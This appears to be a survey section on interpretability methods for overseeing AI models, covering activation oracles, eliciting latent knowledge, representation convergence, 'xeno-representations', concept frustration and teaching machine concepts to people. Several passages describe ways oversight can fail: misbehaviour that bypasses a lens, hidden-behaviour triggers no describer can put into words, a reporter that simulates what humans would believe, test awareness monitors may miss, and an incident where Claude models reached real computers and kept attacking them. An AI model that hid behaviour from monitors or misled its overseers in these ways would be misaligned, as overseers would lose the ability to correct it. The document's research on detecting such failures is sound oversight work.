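The model also uses information in the remaining 90% or more of the variance. In another experiment, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the model's J-space while it read a Spanish passage. When asked to name a famous author who wrote in the passage's language, the model named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. It must have been using a representation of the language that the swap did not change.

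Character counting works in a similar way. When the model only had to break lines at the right width, no numbers appeared in the J-space, and swapping them there had no effect. When someone asked for the count, the numbers appeared and the same swap changed the answer. Some information outside the J-space can enter it when a task requires that information. Much of the other information outside it seems to be grammar and bookkeeping, and some may look wordless only because the lens has no direction for concepts that take more than one token to write.

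Most importantly for an overseer, a model may still misbehave even if the lens shows nothing wrong. The paper warns that misbehaviour a model has practised enough might bypass the J-space, as ordinary text continuation does. Like written reasoning, the lens may therefore be better at revealing a new plan than a slight bias. Natural language autoencoders are meant to describe the whole activation, so they might catch some of what the lens misses. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that some information, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, is in a form no describer can put into words.

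### Models that answer questions about activations

An overseer with a specific worry may prefer to ask about it directly. In 2024, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt introduced LatentQA, which trains a language model to answer questions about another model's activations. The training examples come from conversations where the other model is given an instruction that determines the correct answer. For instance, if it is told to talk about quantum mechanics, the correct answer to a question about its next reply should say that the reply will be about quantum mechanics.

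*Activation Oracles* (Karvonen, Chua and colleagues, 2025) added classification tasks and practice at predicting the surrounding text to the training, and found that this variety helped the models handle unfamiliar questions. In one demonstration, a model had learned to hint at the word "tree" without saying it, and the oracle identified both the game and the word.

An oracle can also use the question itself to make up an answer. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, found that an oracle made up numbers when they asked it for the answer to an arithmetic problem the model was about to solve. It was also barely better than chance at predicting whether a model was about to answer A or B, with an AUC of 0.55 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect ranking).

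Some of the poor results came from how researchers scored the oracles. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere et al., 2026) found that an oracle's answers about sycophancy were right only 50% of the time, because it tended to say "No" to everything. Its relative confidence in "Yes" and "No" still separated the cases well, with an AUC of 0.83. The scoring method doesn't explain the failure to predict A or B, because that result was already measured by AUC.

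Bauer and colleagues also built better training questions. They split a model's chain of thought in two and asked the oracle about the second part, using activations from the first. They chose questions that were hard to answer from the first part's text. Together with other changes, this raised the score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. The oracles still often invented answers, but asking several times helped. On the secret-word game, single answers were right 46.6% of the time. Keeping only cases where at least eight of ten answers agreed raised this to 94.3%, but left just 19.4% of the cases. Checking for agreement also can't catch a mistake that the oracle makes every time.

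## What if a model uses concepts that humans lack?

An oracle that makes the same mistake every time may have learned a different task from the one its developers intended. They want it to report what a model's activations represent, but they often have to train it on answers that people only believe to be right. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, explain how these two tasks can require different answers. The problem is worst under ontology mismatch, where the overseers' concepts do not map cleanly onto the model's.

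### The diamond in the vault

Christiano and colleagues imagine an AI system that operates a high-security vault to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. People judge whether the predicted footage looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted footage they would approve of.

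Many of the action sequences are too complicated for people to follow, so people can judge them only by the footage. If a thief swaps the diamond for a perfect fake, the footage looks as good as if the thief had failed. More cameras would help, but a capable enough system might find actions that fool all of them. Still, the predictor has to get the footage right, so something in its computation presumably reflects the swap. The developers want to extract that information by asking the predictor whether the diamond is still in the room.

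To do this, they train a reporter that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions. They can train it only on cases where people are confident of the answer, and two very different reporters would do well on those cases.

A direct translator converts the predictor's representation of the scene into human concepts. Suppose the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, while people think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a thief's bag or out of the country. The translator finds the points that contain diamond and checks which of those places they are in. A human simulator instead uses the predicted footage and the actions to work out what a person who saw them would believe.

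| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? | Label a person would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | A diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | An empty pedestal | No | No | No |
| A thief leaves a perfect fake | A diamond | No | Yes | Yes |

The two reporters give the same answers wherever people can tell what happened, so training does not favour the translator. Adding the perfect fake to the training data would make matters worse, because people would label it "yes" and training would penalise the translator for answering correctly.

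### Why better data may not be enough

Christiano and colleagues test possible remedies with a game in which one researcher proposes a training method and another looks for any conceivable case where it would produce a bad reporter.

Suppose a trusted person tampers with the vault herself and labels the results. She knows which of a hundred software flaws she exploited, although someone watching would probably miss it. This catches a reporter that imitates an ordinary observer, but not one that imitates a very careful observer who checks for all hundred. The second reporter would still fail if the system later used an attack based on physics that no human understands.

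Developers could then use AI assistants to teach people the physics. But training a network to predict something may take much less computation than finding out why the prediction works, so people might never catch up. As a last resort, they could adopt whatever model of the world predicts best, even if nobody would have discovered it by ordinary science. That model might have no variable for "diamond" or "thief", and people could then not use it to answer the question they care about.

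Developers could also try to make training favour the translator, for example by penalising complicated reporters. A translator needs only a dictionary from the predictor's concepts to ours, while a simulator needs a model of how people reason. But the dictionary gets longer as the predictor's concepts get further from ours. To count the people in a room, a translator might have to identify atoms from fields, then molecules, then solid bodies. The simulator stays the same size because it depends only on people, so with a large enough mismatch, a complexity penalty would favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalising computing time, since a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they found possible failures there too.

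They doubt that the mismatch will be as tidy as the one between describing the world as atoms and describing it as solid objects. A model might instead predict social trends from principles that don't involve what any individual believes. They worry most about messy mismatches, where nobody could describe the model's concepts as higher-level or lower-level versions of ours.

Christiano and colleagues rejected a remedy as soon as they could imagine a case that defeated it. This method shows what could go wrong but not how likely it is, and they were unsure whether ontology mismatch made up 50% or 5% of the remaining difficulty. Developers can also train reporters on questions whose answers they know without having to judge, as LatentQA does with instructions given to the model. This works only for content developers can put into the model themselves, which excludes most of what they want to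 discover.

### Reasons to expect shared concepts

Large mismatches between human and model concepts may be rare. The alignment researcher John Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis gives a reason to expect most good models to represent something like "diamond". Most details of a physical system make no difference a short distance away. The air in a car tyre contains over a trillion trillion molecules, but its effect on the ride depends almost entirely on a few quantities such as pressure and temperature. Anything that predicts the ride would benefit from representing those quantities and ignoring the individual molecules.

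Wentworth's hypothesis is true only if the world allows such summaries, different learners arrive at the same ones, and those are the ones people use. Researchers have mostly tested whether different learners agree.

In 2024, Huh and colleagues proposed that networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they learned from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis. Their main evidence came from comparing vision models with language models on pictures and their captions. Suppose a vision model's activations for a picture of a ferry are closest to those for ten other pictures, and a language model's activations for the ferry's caption are closest to those for ten other captions. If three of those captions belong to three of those pictures, the overlap is 0.3. With 1,024 pairs, unrelated models would overlap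 by about 0.01 (10 ÷ 1,023). More capable language models overlapped more with the vision models.

### The Aristotelian correction

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), a global measure, compares the two models' complete tables of similarities between items to test whether the models agree on the overall arrangement. CKA scores also seemed to rise with capability, but *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that much of the rise came from the size of the models.

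One cause is that CKA gives even unrelated models a positive score, which grows as the activation vectors get longer relative to the number of items. The other is that researchers often compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match. Comparing a 24-layer model with a 32-layer model this way gives 768 chances to find a high score by luck.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both by shuffling the captions so that they no longer matched the pictures, then repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the best layers. They did this many times and set the new zero at the score that only about 5% of shuffles exceeded. If the new zero is 0.5, a raw score of 0.6 becomes (0.6 − 0.5) ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.2.

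Across 204 pairs of models, this correction reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. As the language models became more capable, the paired models agreed more on which items were neighbours, but not on how far apart the items were. Gröger and colleagues so proposed a weaker, "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis, since models that agreed on every distance would also agree on neighbours.

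Two later papers dispute where the agreement stops. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) points out that neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and uses them. To separate these two differences, the paper compares models' minimum spanning trees, which connect all the items using the shortest total length of links. Models increasingly agreed on which links belonged to the tree, so some global structure seemed to converge.

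Agreement fell when You and colleagues also required the links to have similar lengths. They multiplied each shared link by exp(−|ln *d*₁ − ln *d*₂| ÷ τ), where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are its rescaled lengths in the two models. A smaller τ makes the test stricter. If one length is 10% greater than the other, the link keeps 91% of its value at τ = 1 but less than 0.01% at τ = 0.01. Agreement grew less with capability as the test became stricter.

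Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the tree mostly repeats the neighbour test. A minimum spanning tree always contains the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these made up about 88% of the links the models shared. They also question the correction for size. In the LLaMA-1 family of language models, the correction turned a rising trend of 0.68 into a falling one of −0.85, and they could predict this drop using only features of each individual model. When they compared fixed layers instead of searching for the best match, CKA's trend kept its direction after correction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

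Even neighbour overlap depends on the number of items. *Back into Plato's Cave* found that the overlap collapsed on larger collections. But the ten nearest neighbours are the closest 1% of 1,000 items and the closest 0.01% of 100,000, so the larger test requires much finer agreement. Shi and colleagues attribute at least part of the collapse to this stricter requirement.

### Why agreement between models is not enough

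Even if the Platonic hypothesis is entirely right, it would only mean that models agree with one another. Pierucci and colleagues treat whether models share a representation and whether people can understand it as separate questions, because two models could converge on a distinction that has no human description. They mention a hypothesis that features shared across networks are more likely to match activity in human brains, but such a match would not mean that the person could put the feature into words.

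The models in these comparisons also learned from photographs that people chose to take and text that people wrote, so some of the agreement may come from people rather than from structure that every learner would find. The agreement is reassuring about everyday subjects. It is less reassuring about a system that learns from laboratory measurements or its own experiments, because that training would not push it towards human categories in the same way.

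The tests can also miss the distinction an overseer cares about. A picture of a vault with a real diamond and a picture of one with a perfect fake would be near neighbours for almost any vision model, and for people. Two models could agree about nearly all of a picture's neighbours even if only one of them represented whether the diamond was real.

### More distinctions than descriptions

Some distinctions might have no adequate human counterpart. Pierucci and colleagues call a representation of such a distinction a xeno-representation, and they support the idea with an argument from set theory.

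If a model's activations can vary continuously, some of their properties have no finite description. A description is a finite string of symbols from some alphabet, so we could in principle list every description in order. A property is a set of possible activations. There are infinitely many possible activations, so we can choose a different one for each description on the list. Now define a property that each chosen activation has exactly when its description does not apply to it. This property differs from every description on the list in at least one case, so no description picks it out. Cantor's theorem generalises this reasoning and implies that properties without a description vastly outnumber those with one.

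The proof is sound but shows little about AI. It applies equally to a thermometer, if we treat temperature as continuous, and nobody thinks thermometers contain concepts that humans lack. The properties the proof produces are arbitrary sets. Pierucci and colleagues grant that it is an empirical question which properties a trained model represents and whether people can describe them.

They also grant that real networks store numbers with limited precision, so the number of possible activations is finite and every property has a finite description in principle. The difficulty is then the length of the description. Forty units that are each on or off have about 1.1 trillion possible activations, and describing an arbitrary property would take one bit for each, or about 137 gigabytes.

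But a trained network cannot compute arbitrary properties. If it computes a property from those 40 units using 1,000 weights of 16 bits each, the weights take up 2 kilobytes and, together with the network's design, completely specify that property. So every distinction a trained model uses has a finite description, although nobody may be able to learn anything from it. The set-theory argument is about properties that nobody could even point to, unlike xeno-representations, which are supposed to be things we can point to and still not understand.

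### Identifying a representation before interpreting it

Pierucci and colleagues propose a more useful way to find out whether such representations exist. It reverses the usual order, which starts with a human concept.

1. Find an internal structure that recurs across many prompts, without requiring it to mean anything.
2. Change it and measure what happens, then compare the result with random changes of the same size. Use fresh data and a fixed procedure, since anyone who searches through enough structures and effects will find a few striking coincidences.
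3. Map its relations to other representations, such as which ones are close to it and which transformations leave it unchanged.
4. Only then try to name it, using several methods.

The measured effect of a representation may be meaningless to people. In one invented example, strengthening a representation makes it more likely that the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a". A structure is a candidate xeno-representation if its location and effects stay stable while attempts to label it give weak or inconsistent results.

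However, labels could also be inconsistent because the labelling model is poor, the structure mixes several ordinary concepts, or people have not thought of the right concept yet. The procedure could therefore rule out a candidate by finding a good label, but it could hardly prove that no label exists. Pierucci and colleagues ran no experiments, and all of their proposed xeno-representations are hypothetical.

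Current models offer evidence of a milder mismatch, in which a familiar human concept fits them badly. Overseers often ask whether a model knows it is being tested. Pierucci and colleagues cite experiments suggesting that detecting a test, behaving differently because of it, and having a representation of it that researchers can steer may be partly independent of each other. "Test awareness" could then be a loose group of states, and a monitor built for one might miss the others.

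Pierucci and colleagues also describe Anthropic's review of incidents in which Claude models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake let them reach real computers. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation despite substantial evidence that it was not, and making the evidence clearer did not reliably stop its attacks. Anthropic cautioned against inferring what the model believed from its chain of thought alone. Pierucci and colleagues do not claim that a xeno-representation was involved. But if a reporter were asked whether the model believed the computers were real, there might be no simple answer to translate.

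### Davidson's objection

The philosopher Donald Davidson argued in *On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme* (1974) that we cannot make sense of concepts that are wholly untranslatable into our own. He was writing about people who supposedly see the world through radically different schemes. For their scheme to count as a way of describing the world, they must have a language and say mostly true things in it. But he held that we cannot understand what it is for a sentence to be true apart from our ability to translate it. If we could translate nothing they said, we would have no grounds for thinking they were speaking a language.

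Davidson also considered cases where translation fails only in part. We can work out what someone's words mean only if we assume that they share most of our beliefs. Any remaining failure can then look like a difference in either concepts or opinions, and he saw no clear way to tell which. An overseer could face this problem if a model called a risky software change "safe". The model might be wrong about the software, or it might use "safe" to mean something different from what she means.

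Davidson's argument counts against a model whose concepts are all alien, but language models write sentences that people understand, so there is plenty of shared ground. The argument is less effective against a few isolated xeno-representations. Pierucci and colleagues define a representation by what it tracks and what it does in the computation, so showing that one exists does not require translating it. A follower of Davidson could reply that this shows a mechanism, not a concept, and that talk of alien "meanings" is misleading. That would be a fair objection to the name, but an unexplained mechanism that leads to harmful actions is a problem for an overseer whether or not it counts as a concept.

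People can describe something even if they have no single word for it. Russian has separate basic words for light blue and dark blue, and English speakers can express the same difference by adding "light" or "dark." Pierucci and colleagues imagine a feature that responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that avoids the expected chord, and an exception that changes how a legal rule applies. They admit that "expectation violation" partly captures it, and someone who studied enough examples might well improve on that description.

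### Concept frustration

Researchers can look for signs that their list of concepts is missing one, without interpreting the unknown representation directly. *Concept frustration*, from March 2026, does this by checking whether a hidden concept is inconsistent with how two known concepts relate.

Its main example is a traveller who thinks the Earth is flat and navigates by her distances to the North and South Poles. She expects one distance to rise whenever the other falls. With the Earth's radius as 1 and distances measured along a sphere at her depth, she is 1.57 from each pole when she is on the equator. If she travels 30 degrees north, the distances become 1.05 and 2.09, as she expects. If she instead goes halfway down to the Earth's centre, both fall to 0.79. She needs a third concept, depth, to explain this.

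The test uses only the signs of the relations among three concepts, two known and one hidden. The three are frustrated if the sign of the relation between the known concepts differs from the product of the signs of their relations with the hidden one. Physicists use the same rule for groups of magnets in which no arrangement satisfies every interaction between neighbours.

| Known concepts with each other | Hidden with first known | Hidden with second known | Product of the hidden concept's signs | Frustrated? |
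|---|---|---|---|---|
| − | − | − | + | Yes: the flat-Earth case |
| − | + | − | − | No |
| + | + | − | − | Yes |
| + | + | + | + | No |

In practice, the known concepts are directions learned by a concept bottleneck, and the candidates for the hidden concept come from a sparse autoencoder. Each pair of known concepts gets its score from the candidate that contradicts them most strongly. If that candidate's similarities to the two concepts are −0.6 and −0.5, the score is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3.

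The result depends on how we measure similarity between directions. Euclidean geometry treats every part of an activation equally, even parts that have nothing to do with the task. The paper's alternative gives more weight to changes that affect a separate classifier's answer, and it averages this effect over inputs where the classifier is unsure. For example, the directions (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a Euclidean similarity of (1 − 9) ÷ 10 = −0.8, so they look opposed. If the second number matters only 1% as much to the task as the first, the similarity becomes (1 − 0.09) ÷ (1 + 0.09), or about 0.83, and they look closely aligned.

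The researchers simulated a treasure hunt on a round Earth and on a flat one, where depth has no effect on the other distances. Across 50 runs of each, the average task-aligned score was 0.198 for the round Earth and 0.126 for the flat one (p = 0.0054). With Euclidean geometry, the difference was not significant (p = 0.118). The task-aligned score was well above zero even on the flat Earth, so a single score cannot show that a concept is missing. They tried five definitions of "unsure" and kept the one with the strongest effect, which makes the p-value misleadingly low, although the other four gave effects in the same direction.

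The simulation also doesn't quite match the story. At any one depth, one distance always rises as the other falls, but the researchers drew depths evenly from the surface to the centre. Across all depths, the correlation between the distances works out at about +0.14, because going deeper shortens both. By the sign rule, that combination is not frustrated. It is therefore unclear whether the higher score came from the contradiction in the story or from some other difference between the two worlds.

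A larger set of simulations controlled the relations among concepts. Bottleneck models were right 78.3% of the time when the hidden concepts were unrelated to the known ones, 71.8% when they agreed, and 69.9% when they contradicted each other. An unconstrained model scored 93.6% in both of the last two cases, so contradiction did not make the task itself harder. Most of the bottleneck models' drop from 78.3% came from the hidden concepts being related to the known ones at all, and contradiction added only about 2 points.

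### Results on headlines and birds

*Concept frustration* also reports two tests on real data, detecting sarcasm in 28,000 news headlines and telling gulls from terns in 887 photographs. In each test, the researchers trained one bottleneck with two concepts and another with those two plus a third, then measured the frustration between the original two.

| | Sarcastic headlines | Gulls and terns |
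|---|---|---|
| Original concepts | Positive sentiment, negative sentiment | White upperparts, gull-like shape |
| Added concept | Intensity of sentiment | Solid wing pattern |
| Average frustration, before and after | 0.045 → 0.005 (p = 0.0488) | 0.068 → 0.006 (p = 0.0488) |
| Accuracy, before and after | 72.8% → 80.5% (p = 0.058) | 63.9% → 75.5% (p = 0.097) |

Adding the missing concept changed how the model represented the other two, so that they better fit the features the autoencoder had found. There was again no difference under Euclidean geometry. But the evidence is weak. Both p-values for frustration are just below 0.05, and they come from ten overlapping splits of the same data, which makes them look stronger than they are. In the sarcasm task, the typical drop in frustration was only about 0.003, so a few splits produced most of the average change. The gains in accuracy would be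 useful if real, but neither is statistically significant.

In both tasks, the researchers chose a missing concept they could already name and knew would conflict with the other two. If a model used a concept that no human had, the method could at best pick out a direction in the autoencoder's dictionary, and someone would still have to work out what that direction meant.

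## Can people learn a model's concepts?

Someone who finds an unfamiliar direction in a model could try to learn it, much as chess students learn an idea by studying positions where it works, and then name it. This would add to the human vocabulary instead of limiting the model to existing words. Researchers have tried this in chess, where programs have outplayed people for decades and anyone can check whether an idea wins games.

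### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, learned chess by playing against itself, without studying human games. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and people lack, then tried to teach those concepts to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

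AlphaZero's neural network estimates who is winning and which moves are promising, and a search uses those estimates to explore possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation AlphaZero chose with ones it rejected. If *z*⁺ₜ and *z*⁻ₜ are the network's activations *t* moves into a chosen and a rejected line, they looked for a direction *v* such that

*v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ at every step *t*

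while keeping the entries of *v* small in total, so that most of them are zero. Such a direction picks out something the chosen plan has more of throughout, such as active pieces. For plans that avoid something, such as losing a piece, they reversed the inequality. They also tried the method on concepts people had already labelled. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), the directions it found fitted between 73% and 100% of unseen examples, depending on the kind of concept and the layer.

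Many of the directions were familiar ideas or applied to only one position, so the researchers filtered them. They used only positions where two late versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move, which favours ideas it learned late. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the concept's examples. They trained the earlier version on some of the examples, tested it on others, and compared the result with training on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test removed 97.6% of the concepts.

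The last filter was for novelty. The researchers recorded the network's activations on positions from AlphaZero's games and from human games, then tried to rebuild each concept from the main directions in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if the activations from AlphaZero's games always gave the better reconstruction, which removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would survive both filters.

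Each grandmaster studied three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then saw AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody gave them a name or description for any concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
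|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| All four | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) | +22 |

A grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before being taught one concept and two of four new ones afterward. In one of the first puzzles, he or she developed a bishop to its natural square. AlphaZero took two moves to get the bishop there, first attacking from another square to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king. That weakness later lets White give up the queen and still stand better. The grandmaster did not seem to learn another concept, which involved giving up material for more space. He or she found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the teaching but rejected its move in a later one because Black seemed able to keep an extra pawn.

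### How much the chess study shows

The study had no control group. The grandmasters might have improved as much after seeing AlphaZero's play in random positions, because it would have encouraged them to look for strange moves in general. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level are less open to such priming because they routinely look for unobvious ideas. The researchers used random positions as a comparison when teaching the student network, but not when teaching people. *Not All Explanations are Created Equal* (2025) describes a stronger design, in which people learning two basic chess tactics get useful explanations, empty ones or none.

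The new puzzles may also have been easier than the old ones, although the researchers assigned puzzles to the two rounds at random. The scoring could have hidden some learning, because grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then played something else.

The reported standard error also looks too small. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. But scores rose on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed level on 3 and fell on 2, and with that split the standard error must be at least about 0.32. The gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors above zero, which is still decent evidence of improvement but much weaker than the published figures imply.

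The grandmasters saw only concepts that a neural network had already learned from examples, so the result provides little evidence about whether people can learn the 97.6% that failed this test.

Professional Go provides evidence from far more players but with less control. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) measured how strongly the unsettled areas of a board depend on one another. In games from 1980 to 2026, professionals came to sustain more of this interdependence, moving closer to the level of a strong Go program. The increase was sharpest after AlphaGo beat a top professional in 2016, but it began around 2008, when Go programs were much weaker. The study can't show whether the increase came from learning from machines or from other changes in the game.

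A controlled experiment shows that machine discoveries can spread among people, at least when they are simple. *Experimental Evidence for the Propagation and Preservation of Machine Discoveries* (Brinkmann, Eisenmann and colleagues, 2025) reports how 1,155 people played a game in which the best strategy was to accept early losses to reach larger rewards. Only one of 600 people in the human-only groups discovered it. In 15 other groups, the first generation included three machine players that had learned the strategy, and later generations could copy players from the previous generation. Nine of these groups kept the strategy to the end, four generations after the machines had gone. In each generation, about 30% to 50% of the players could also explain the strategy in writing, so many were doing more than copying moves.

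### Training a new word into a frozen model

The grandmasters had no words for what they learned, but people usually need words to discuss a concept and combine it with others. Hewitt and colleagues therefore propose new words (neologisms) for concepts that people and models don't share. They accept that a long description in ordinary language might work, but point out that we would struggle to talk about houses, or to coin "houseboat", if we had to describe a house every time. A new word also reminds researchers that they still have to find out what a unit in a network tracks, whereas a name like "sentiment neuron" suggests that it tracks what people mean by sentiment.

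A language model stores each token in its vocabulary as an embedding, the list of numbers that enters the first layer when the token appears. To add a word, the researchers create a new embedding and put the word in prompts such as "Give me a ___ answer". They pair each prompt with a response that shows the concept and one that doesn't, and adjust the embedding until the model is more likely to give the first. They leave the rest of the model unchanged, so it behaves exactly as before when nobody uses the word.

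They first used this to teach human concepts to Gemma. When they asked for responses of a set length, such as 600 to 1,000 words, the original model never complied on the test prompts. It complied much more often when a trained word replaced "ensure" in the instruction. Another trained word, which stood for diversity, made Gemma's guesses much more varied when it was asked repeatedly to guess a number from 1 to 9. Without that word, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7, so after 100 guesses it had about a 20% chance of having hit a randomly chosen target. Choosing each number with equal probability would give a chance of 1 − (8/9)¹⁰, or about 69%, after ten guesses.

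These examples help people control a model but don't teach them anything about its concepts. To teach people what Gemma rates as good, Hewitt and colleagues had it score its own responses, then trained a new word on the contrast between the best and worst. Using the word to ask for an extremely good answer produced effusive writing, while asking for the opposite produced a refusal. Gemma scored these kinds of answer 3.8 and 3.2 out of 5 on average. The difference is modest, but it gives a person some idea of what the model rates as good.

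### When models explain their new words

People can also ask a model what a new word means. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), Gemma described new words, such as one for incorrect answers, that it had learned only from examples. To check each description, the researchers put it in the prompt in place of the word and measured how much it closed the gap between the model's usual behaviour and the training examples. On average over seven concepts, the words themselves closed 92% of the gap, long descriptions 83%, and the model's first suggested synonym 25%.

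Gemma suggested an especially odd synonym, "lack", for a word that meant single-sentence answers. Asking for "a lack answer" cut its responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, which closed 65% of the gap between the original length and the training examples' average of 1.2. It also shortened the answers of Gemini 2.5 Flash, another Google model. The researchers call "lack" a machine-only synonym because it works on models but makes little sense to people.

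A description can therefore pass this check without teaching a person the concept. The description of the word for incorrect answers included instructions to reply with random words or strings of characters. It closed 127% of the gap, but someone reading it would expect gibberish rather than ordinary mistakes.

People had chosen most of these concepts and could already name them. A harder concept, with no everyday name, was a response to which a stronger Gemini model would assign a higher probability than to a reference response. Gemma produced such responses 67% of the time with a trained word, compared with 28% with five examples in the prompt. This shows that a word can convey an unfamiliar machine concept to another model, but the researchers did not test whether people could learn it.

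A separate group, Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), had mixed results with combining words in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. In Mistral 7B, an open model, they trained one word for short answers and another for answers suited to children. The word for short answers closed 95.5% of the gap, about the same as a plain instruction. Using both words together lowered the child-friendliness score from 69.2% to 23.4%. When asked to describe the child-friendly word, the model sometimes made up words, such as "Mutexpoitary", which would not help a person learn the concept.

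### Learning through conversation

*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025) proposes that language models teach people the models' own concepts, adapting to what each person already knows. In agentic interpretability, a model holds an extended conversation with a person, keeps track of what she understands, and offers explanations without waiting for the right question. She in turn comes to understand how the model works. The paper contrasts this with inspecting a model's activations, where the model plays no active part.

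A chess model might detect that a player understands sacrifices but struggles with slow positional plans. It could then set puzzles just beyond her ability and answer questions about them. The grandmasters in the AlphaZero study had no such help and could not ask why their own move was worse. Explanations in words may also work when examples don't. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) cites an experiment by Muggleton and colleagues (2018) in which people could not reliably infer a concept from examples but could apply a definition a machine had learned.

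Kim and colleagues offer hypothetical examples rather than experiments, and they warn that models often can't correctly explain their own behavior. Even a fluent model could therefore teach its own concepts poorly.

### Predicting new cases

Kim and colleagues suggest testing whether a person has learned a model's concept by asking her to predict how the model would apply it to cases she has not seen. For example, she might predict whether the model would call a particular response to a prompt good. Her score is the share of these cases where her prediction matches the model's verdict.

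Suppose a model rates answers as good if their language is flowery, but a person who was taught how it rates answers has misunderstood and thinks it rates long answers as good. She has to predict its ratings of 20 new answers, 10 of which it rates as good. Tossing a coin would get 10 right on average, and 15 or more only about 2% of the time.

| New answers | Number | Model's verdict | Her prediction |
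|---|---|---|---|
| Flowery and long | 8 | Good | Good |
| Flowery and short | 2 | Good | Not good |
| Plain and long | 2 | Not good | Good |
| Plain and short | 8 | Not good | Not good |

She gets 16 out of 20, well above chance, with the wrong concept. Her mistake shows only on the four answers where flowery language and length don't go together, and she gets all four wrong. If the model had called 16 of the 20 answers good, she could also have scored 80% by saying "good" every time. A fair test therefore needs a baseline, ideally her own score before the teaching, and cases that distinguish the concept from others people are likely to confuse with it.

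In *Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs*, Press and Golubev (2026) test chess explanations by showing language models positions that follow from a strong move and from a weaker one, and asking for rules that distinguish them. They then try each rule on new positions of both kinds and on near misses, where a later mistake has thrown away the advantage. A rule's score is its lowest accuracy across the three kinds of position. A rule such as "Black has a pawn on d6" may fit every example but get every near miss wrong, and so score 0.

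Claude Fable 5 averaged 3.1% when asked directly, and 29.6% with a method that first searched for rules that hold across many games. With eight positions of each kind, tossing a coin for every position would average about 35%. A sound rule that seldom applies can also score badly, so the explanations weren't necessarily worthless. But a student who relied on them would often go wrong in new positions. The test measures whether a rule is good chess, which may differ from the engine's reason for choosing the move.

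In a similar test reported in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), 32 people tried to distinguish text a model produced early in training from text it produced later, with hints about what had changed. Most hints from sparse autoencoder features improved their accuracy. Only one hint written by a language model helped, perhaps because the others described broad patterns that are hard to see in a short sample.

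### Limits outside the chessboard

Expert time is the most obvious constraint. In Schut and colleagues' study, four of the world's best chess players covered 13 chess concepts between them. The researchers chose champions because they suspected that only people at the frontier of a subject could learn concepts beyond it, and few fields have many such people available. Language models can stand in for students while researchers develop a teaching method, but Kim and colleagues accept that the final test must involve people.

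What the experts learn may also not apply to the next model. *Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) trained a new word in the same way in three models. Before any further training, using the word multiplied the odds of a reckless answer by about 2 to 5 in Qwen and had no effect in Gemma. In OLMo, it had no more effect than any other one-word prompt. Some meanings carry over, as "lack" did from Gemma to Gemini, but an overseer can't assume that they will. *Transferable XAI* (2026) notes that people who move to a new AI system can apply too little of what they learned about the old one, or too much. Applying too much is more dangerous for an overseer, because she might think she understands a warning sign whose meaning has changed.

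Learners may also have trouble noticing a bad teacher. When Press and Golubev showed 15 titled chess players pairs of explanations, the players preferred the one from the better method in 59.9% of choices (95% confidence interval 48.5% to 70.9%), which is hardly distinguishable from chance. *Preparing Students for AI-Powered Materials Discovery* (2026) describes experiments by Shaw and Nave in which faulty AI help made people less accurate, and AI help inflated their confidence even after errors.

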